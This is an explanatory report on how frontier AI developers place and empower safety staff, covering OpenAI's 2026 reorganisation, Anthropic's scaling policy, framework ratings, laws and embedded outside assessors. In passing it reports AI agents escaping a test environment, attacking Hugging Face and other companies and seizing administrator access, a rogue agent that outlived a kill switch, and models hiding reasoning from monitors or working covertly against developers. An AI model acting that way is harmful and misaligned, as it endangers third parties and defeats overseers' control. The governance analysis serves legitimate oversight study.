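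The announcement changed who managed the safety staff, but the company's leaders apparently still decided on releases with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI didn't publish a budget for the teams, so the 20% of its computing power that it promised Superalignment remains the only share it has publicly pledged to a safety team.

### Was there still a Preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided responsibility for biological, cyber and other risks among senior staff in existing teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

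ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

Both sides therefore agree that different senior people were responsible for different hazards, but they disagree about whether those people still formed a team. Constantin, who updated her article after the denial, notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. She also writes that nobody seemed to have lost their job, and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

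The dispute over the supposed disbanding is partly about wording. OpenAI had already said in April 2025, more than a year earlier, that preparedness work was spread across several teams. In early 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, who was still on its staff in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The August statement named Jain and the three subjects but didn't mention the head of preparedness post.

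It matters more whether anyone still looks at all the hazards together. Constantin's original article said that no single team did so any longer. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does, since all three leaders report to her. But she also runs the rest of the safety organisation, so she may not have enough time to compare their findings. Without that comparison, a cyber specialist and a biologist might each judge a model acceptable without noticing that it could help someone break into a laboratory's computers and then use what was stored there.

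Another argument for splitting the work is that a biologist who sits with other biologists is likely to design better tests than one in a small general team. OpenAI's specialists could work like the embedded risk managers at JPMorgan Private Bank if Jain, and not the heads of the teams where they sit, sets their pay and duties. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who sets them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Events soon seemed to support both Chen and his critics. The first was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July, but it came within days of the reorganisation. The people who designed that test and its safeguards had presumably done most of their work under the old structure, so the attack is weak evidence about the new one.

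The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. OpenAI halted the model's rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. By then the safety teams had been under Glaese for more than two months.

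The company gave up a launch after researchers raised concerns, which counts against the critics' strongest objection, that a safety team inside research can't stop a product. The critics could still be right that such a team will stop fewer dangerous products than an independent one would.

If a powerful safety team stopped one major release in ten and a weak team stopped one in twenty (both numbers are invented), the powerful team would have a 27% chance of stopping at least one of three releases, and the weak team would have a 14% chance. Seeing at least one of the three stopped would therefore only about double the odds that the team is powerful rather than weak.

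Even that may be too generous, because OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked another company that summer, and 42 state attorneys general had been investigating it since before the reorganisation. It had also just strengthened its board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had joined the board's safety committee, which had the final say on new models, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI might therefore have shelved the model wherever it had placed its safety staff.

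The episode also doesn't show that integration worked as Chen had hoped. He wanted safety staff to influence models early, but OpenAI stopped this model when it was nearly ready for release. Perhaps the problem couldn't have been found sooner, or perhaps the training team heard about it earlier and carried on. The public record doesn't establish whether the researchers who objected belonged to the safety teams.

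### A resignation and three dismissals

That autumn David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, resigned after more than three years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic he called its culture "broken". Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that OpenAI was not careful enough as it "springs from one launch to the next".

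Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI for fixing problems only after they appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted AI developers to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who add layers of protection so that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's speed made this nearly impossible.

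Robinson wrote the safety report for each launch, so he was well placed to see whether the work behind it was rushed. But he blamed a way of working that he saw across the industry, and he had been at OpenAI under several structures. His account supports the view that pressure to release products can make a safety team ineffective. It gives no particular reason to think that moving the team in July caused the problem.

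Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been pressing the company to keep its models' reasoning visible. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some possible designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Balesni and others proposed that companies agree to avoid such designs, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

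Their position inside the company gave them good access to its leaders. Balesni posted a related proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. Balesni says he also discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive. This is roughly the early influence Chen had promised, although Balesni might have had the same access under the previous arrangement.

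In September a news site published design details of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had allowed Balesni to speak with him about the proposal. It had also assigned Korbak to work with METR, an outside group that was investigating the Hugging Face attack and had hired Greenblatt to help.

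OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, which refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The three deny sharing any confidential information outside the company and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

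Wang's case differs from the others. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders can't tell which side is right.

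The dismissals may affect safety work even if OpenAI had a good reason for all three. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups, though he has an obvious interest in saying this. If he is right, OpenAI may hear about fewer problems. It could reduce the fear by adopting his suggestion of clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors.

Concerns about outside access bear more directly on the July reorganisation. According to OpenAI, Glaese wanted to keep outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. An executive responsible for research has good reason to protect its secrets, and here the same executive was also responsible for safety. A separate head of safety might have argued for more openness, but would still have worked for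 a company with secrets to protect. Anthropic also withholds its model designs from METR.

What happened after July doesn't settle the argument between Chen and his critics. OpenAI changed the reporting line while it was preparing to sell shares, facing investigations, replacing senior staff and building more dangerous models. Safety leaders had been leaving since 2024, well before the change. A useful comparison would need records of every serious concern staff raised before and after July, when in a model's development they raised it, and what managers did next. OpenAI may have those records, but it hasn't published them.

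### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 it became the first developer to publish a framework for deciding what precautions increasingly capable models need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. That version also required Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to look after the policy.

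The officer has considerable formal power. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the officer approves relevant decisions to train or release models and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Staff report on a model's abilities and safeguards to the officer and the chief executive, who make the decision and share it with the board. Employees can tell the officer anonymously if they think the company is breaking the policy. If the complaint is about the officer, the policy calls for a way to take it to the board.

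A duty to approve a release comes close to a hold right, because withholding approval should stop the release. The officer's independence is less clear. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan was senior enough to be heard, but he also helped lead the research whose results he had to judge. In this respect, Anthropic was more like OpenAI after July 2026 than the two companies' reputations suggest.

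In version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise that the officer was there to protect, which was to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on published risk reports and a plan for future safety work. An officer can enforce a required pause much more easily than a duty to report, since a company can publish a frank report about a danger and then carry on.

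The company has nevertheless held models back. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics in October 2026 by pointing out that it had withheld its Mythos model from release for four months. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin training its next leading model in January instead of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that companies must slow down enough to work safely.

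Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

The new staff should know how the company trains its models, and the work they are joining is often understaffed. But as far as is known, the announcement gave them no new authority, and Anthropic could move them back when training starts in January. If their promotions still depend on the managers of their old teams, some may hesitate to cause problems for those managers.

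Anthropic also plans to experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains a model that goes beyond the best existing ones, which may be easier to keep up than a transfer of staff. During the wait, the company won't use the model for research into making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Because the wait is automatic, a junior tester doesn't have to risk a career by objecting, and nobody can use a reassuring early result to hurry testers during those two weeks. Amodei can still abandon the experiment, because no outside body requires it.

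Anthropic's top leadership made the decisions behind its recent delays. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the latest one, and he called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This is good evidence that he was willing to give up some of Anthropic's lead, but not that the Responsible Scaling Officer or anyone else could force a delay on an unwilling chief executive.

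### What departing staff and critics say about Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, publicly warning that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told The Wall Street Journal that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, had written in his February resignation letter about how hard it was to let values govern what people at the company did.

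Both men complained mainly about commercial pressure on people who meant well, not about reporting lines. Robinson described the same pressure at OpenAI. Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than a year, so he could say little about how the pressure had changed over time. Still, safety staff made similar complaints at two companies with different histories and formal rules.

Outside critics have focused on Anthropic's promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a list of objections from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. They include the dropped commitment to stop and a second, weaker framework that places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or time, including the delay to Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may make careful decisions while removing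 the rules that would oblige it to keep making them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about placement at the other large developers. The best comparison of their written rules is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

Google DeepMind has safety researchers inside the laboratory that builds Gemini, including Rohin Shah's team. In April 2025 the laboratory described two internal councils. One, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, recommends safety measures for very advanced systems. The other reviews research and projects against the company's AI principles. Its chairs at the time were the chief operating officer and a senior director of responsibility, so people who don't run research do at least some of the reviewing.

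Google DeepMind's safety framework is vaguer than this. Stelling and colleagues note that it refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, and that its wording often lets the company decide later what to do. The company also hasn't published who decides whether to stop a launch after bad test results, or whether Shah's team could insist on stopping one.

In 2025, Meta's framework assigned decisions to a leadership team and described how experts from several fields contribute. It didn't describe a safety department with its own reporting line to senior leadership. The framework also committed Meta to stop developing a model if its protections failed, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that posed the same danger as a competitor's might not qualify.

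xAI, which is now part of SpaceXAI, left itself the most freedom. Its 2025 framework said that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". An earlier draft had included specific limits on dangerous abilities, but the final version left them out. The company also released its Grok 4 model without the published test results that its framework had promised. A safety team in such a company would have few written rules to point to when it objected to a release.

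Frameworks do not fully show what happens inside a company. Google disclosed in September 2026, only after The Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had also attacked another company during testing. Outsiders do not know when the safety staff at either company learned of the attack or whom they told.

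### Scores for the written rules

Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, drawn mainly from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework scored 0% if it didn't mention a practice, 50% if it described the practice in reasonable detail but with important gaps, and 100% only if it met the highest standard. A statement that a company "may" do something scored lower than a statement that it will.

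The criteria fell into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. Criteria within a group carried different weights, but the groups counted equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, and averaged about 34%. OpenAI averaged about 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%.

Three of the governance criteria directly concern placement: whether a central department coordinates all of a company's work on AI risk, whether an executive has specific responsibility for risk, and whether anyone inside the company has the job of challenging management's decisions. The table also includes the scores for having clear rules on whether to proceed with a model.

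| Developer | Central risk department | Risk executive | Internal challenge | Rules for proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |

Most of these companies had thus described how they make decisions, but not who inside the company would challenge them. Anthropic received its 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer. The raters didn't give it a higher score partly because they couldn't tell whether the officer belonged to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which questions them. An officer responsible for both approving a release and challenging that approval would be a weak check.

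OpenAI received its 50% score for its Safety Advisory Group. The raters gave the group 90% as an advisory committee but much less for challenging decisions, because OpenAI's leaders can act without it. That seems fair, since the group has little power if executives don't want its advice.

The scores have serious limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They rated only what the frameworks promised, so a company with good practices but a short document would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises would score well. One researcher gave the first scores for governance and two others reviewed them, but another team might have judged differently. A one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful. SaferAI had also helped write the framework for G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

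The ratings are also out of date for Anthropic, because they covered version 2.2 of its policy. OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 put the safety teams under a new boss, but it probably wouldn't have changed the company's scores much, because the criteria don't cover whom ordinary safety staff report to. This omission is the largest gap in the ratings for questions of placement.

Even so, they suggest that companies could do better by adopting provisions that others already have. A framework that combined the best governance provisions from all 12 would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. G42 had a formal risk committee that included its general counsel and its head of technology risk, and NVIDIA had risk teams with authority to intervene. Neither company builds the most capable models, so such rules may have been less of a burden to them than they would be to OpenAI or Google.

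The arrangements at the five largest developers in the ratings differ most in how much the companies have disclosed.

| Developer | Safety teams report to | Final decision on release | Who else can hold a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | The company's leaders; the board can reverse their decision | The Safety Advisory Group can only advise; any hold right for testers is not public |
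| Anthropic | Not public | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the May 2025 policy | The officer, by refusing approval; what happens if the chief executive disagrees is not public |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Governance bodies that its framework doesn't name | Not public |
| Meta | Not public | A leadership team, under the 2025 framework | Not public |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public |

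## Board committees, legal duties and outside assessors

OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a research executive since July 2026, but a board committee can still stop a release. Staff from outside organisations have also started working inside OpenAI and Anthropic to check what the companies say about safety. A company might use such arrangements to keep its safety staff close to the people who train its models, while relying on the board committee or outsiders for independence. This helps only if the committee or the outsiders can see what is happening and managers can't ignore them.

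### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month that Superalignment's leaders left. Sam Altman was at first a member, so he was helping to oversee himself. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

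The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI became a more ordinary for-profit company. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now owns about a quarter of the business. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general on the new structure, the committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Kolter has a seat on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the business's board. When the business's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits.

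That last rule deals with a weakness in the evidence from banks, where a risk officer who reported to the board might still work for people who wanted more risk. The rule doesn't remove every financial interest, because much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI stock and a long delay could leave it with less to spend on charity.

Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026). He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly. He also asks the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

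The committee is hard to judge that way. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he wouldn't say whether it ever had. 凤凰网 reported that he had made no public comment on that summer's security incidents by the time Christiano joined. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to researchers' concerns and quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, but doesn't mention the committee.

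The committee may have had more influence than this record shows. If managers expect it to reject a model, they may hold the model back themselves, and nobody outside will hear of a veto. But the public record would look much the same if the committee had approved everything.

The power to stop a release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after breaking out of their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of how well OpenAI has kept its restructuring promises, reports that the agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement with California lets the committee review how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, but to use that power, a few part-time directors would need to hear about a worrying training run while it was still going on.

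### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised similar arrangements when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

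A board committee would work differently at different companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. OpenAI's committee belongs to a separate foundation, and an agreement with a state official sets out its powers, so it has a stronger position than a new committee on Alphabet's or Meta's existing board would have.

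The promise of outside checking can also be read narrowly or broadly. ITPro reports that OpenAI says the agreements it signed with four assessors in November support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Each assessor is examining a particular training run, set of tests or kind of misbehaviour. An auditor in Schuett's sense would ask whether the company's whole system for managing risk works and whether the company follows its own rules.

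### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

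Under that chapter, a developer must assign four responsibilities:

- oversight, which goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body;
- ownership, which goes to executives such as the head of research, who manage the risks their own work creates;
- support and monitoring, which goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development;
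- assurance, which goes to somebody such as a head of internal audit, who tells the overseers whether the rest is working.

The scheme closely resembles the three lines model at banks. Signatories must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power, but the code sets no amounts.

The rule on monitoring is the closest thing to a legal requirement on placement, and it is relevant to OpenAI's reorganisation. If OpenAI made Mia Glaese the executive in charge of monitoring, it would seem to break the rule, because she is also responsible for research. OpenAI could comply by giving that job to someone else, and the safety teams could still report to Glaese, because the rule applies to the executive in charge of monitoring, not to everyone who studies or tests for risks.

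California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it is carried out, but each company chooses those practices. California could therefore penalise a company for breaking its published procedure, but not for putting its safety staff under the head of research.

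The law is more specific about whistleblowers. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

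This gives safety staff a way to reach the board whatever the reporting structure. But the protection depends on a person's duties. A training engineer who finds a danger by accident might not qualify, because looking for dangers isn't part of the job. Outside assessors who work for another organisation don't obviously qualify either. Going by the law's wording, a company would protect more of its engineers if it made risk assessment part of every engineer's duties.

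Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits. California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, whereas an audit lets an outsider check whether the company has done what it promised. An auditor can do this no matter whom the safety staff report to, so an audit requirement needn't specify a reporting line. Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies one for ordinary safety researchers.

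OpenAI wrote a single governance framework to cover both European and Californian law. The framework applies to the company's released models. It sometimes also applies to models used only internally, for risks that come from getting around human oversight.

### From testing a model to working inside the company

Until recently, outside groups mostly tested models that were nearly finished, and did so from their own offices. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the model, including a version with fewer restrictions, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

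Government testers can have trouble too. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that they did, but the public had no independent check of that claim.

Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, thinks this approach misses too much. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how it responds to a warning. An outsider can't check those procedures by sending questions to a finished model. Apollo therefore wants assessors inside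 the company, with access equivalent to an employee's.

OpenAI tried a limited version of this between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI let them read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but it escorted them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it relied on, though the researchers hadn't verified this.

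CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the outside researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted, so a reader of the summary can't tell how much the company removed.

Three outsiders, two of them from METR, also investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is very little time for reading the records of about 1,200 agents, and there was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

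### Anthropic and METR

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much broader access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. No end date for the arrangement has been reported.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with the METR team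 as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This may be as useful as access to files, because employees can tell assessors which files to open.

Anthropic and METR had to bargain over such terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outsiders published, because they feared trade secrets would leak. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits on access.

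Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside assessors, and only METR is in the highest so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

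### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups cover different subjects, and the terms of their agreements differ considerably.

| Assessor | Time | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models and periods, relevant code and data, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
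| METR | Not reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is still under discussion | Versions of the model and records from that run | Redaction terms not reported |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, researchers who can explain them | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
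| Goodfire | Not reported | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some |

METR will choose what to look for within the run it is studying and how to test the model. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce's second study should cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That would bring an outsider closer to the decision, though Transluce would study it without taking part.

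Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the best known. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo can explain how the removal affects the conclusions. This is better than the summer pilot, in which the researchers couldn't disclose redactions on their own. Readers may still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

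What employees say is harder to use. OpenAI decides which staff Apollo can speak to, although Apollo may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Control over the list of interviewees can matter even if nobody lies. In a hypothetical case, 200 people have worked on a training run, ten of them know about a problem, and the assessors may interview 20. If the assessors choose the 20 at random, they have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one person who knows. If managers choose, they may pick people who explain the work well and get on with visitors, and these may include none of the ten. A helpful manager could also raise the chance to 100% by putting someone who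 knows on the list. The assessors could not tell which kind of list they had been given.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Anthropic promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule could deter employees who have something awkward to report.

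thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed call the announcement a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after such a promise. Nobody had a good answer.

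Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticises come largely from the companies' own announcements.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

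Both accounts may be accurate, because assessors can have deep access to some things and none to others. An Apollo researcher may see training records that most OpenAI employees never look at, but be unable to ask a nearby employee about them. Still, Altman promised access like an employee's, and the published terms don't give assessors that. Anthropic's agreement with METR makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that such access is impractical, since Anthropic has trade secrets to protect too. OpenAI could still keep the pledge if it treats these agreements as a first step.

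Early signs from the Apollo pilot are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the study, which might prevent a firm conclusion. If the report is accurate, Apollo is at least using its right to describe the limits on its work.

Common labels would help readers compare such agreements. AVERI, an institute that OpenAI's former policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If developers had to state the level of each assessment, it would be harder for them to present a six-week review of their tests as equivalent to months of work by people with access to nearly everything.

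### Whether assessors face the same pressure as employees

An outside assessor usually risks less by being blunt than an employee does. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If OpenAI ended its agreement with METR, nobody at METR would immediately lose a salary. METR also works with several developers, so it doesn't depend entirely on any one of them.

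It depends on developers for access. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them without charge, and it could do much less of its work otherwise. A group that publishes a harsh report may worry that the company will choose a more agreeable assessor next time. SecureBio has a particular reason to be tactful, because Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Outside assessors, like employees, are under pressure to be lenient, though an assessor mostly risks future projects and an employee risks a career.

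Goodfire has more mixed interests. It sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, and its work at OpenAI is mainly for the researchers whose models it will study. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but in its work for OpenAI it still looks more like a specialist helping to improve a product than an auditor.

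Anthropic compares METR's staff to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Their positions are similar, except that Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, while a bank can't remove its inspectors. Even resident inspectors can still receive incomplete information. In 2012, JPMorgan left its Chief Investment Office's results out of some of the reports it sent to its inspectors.

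A developer could reduce the pressure by taking the choice of assessor away from management. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee picked the assessors, set their terms and received their full reports, a research executive who disliked a finding couldn't replace the people who made it. The committee would get information that hadn't passed through management, and could use its power over releases to act on it. None of the published agreements gives an assessor its own right to hold a release.

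The committee and the assessors would also need some independence from each other. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, five years before he joined OpenAI's board. The connection may help the committee understand METR's reports. But a committee member and one of the company's main assessors come from the same small group of researchers, so they may overlook the same things.
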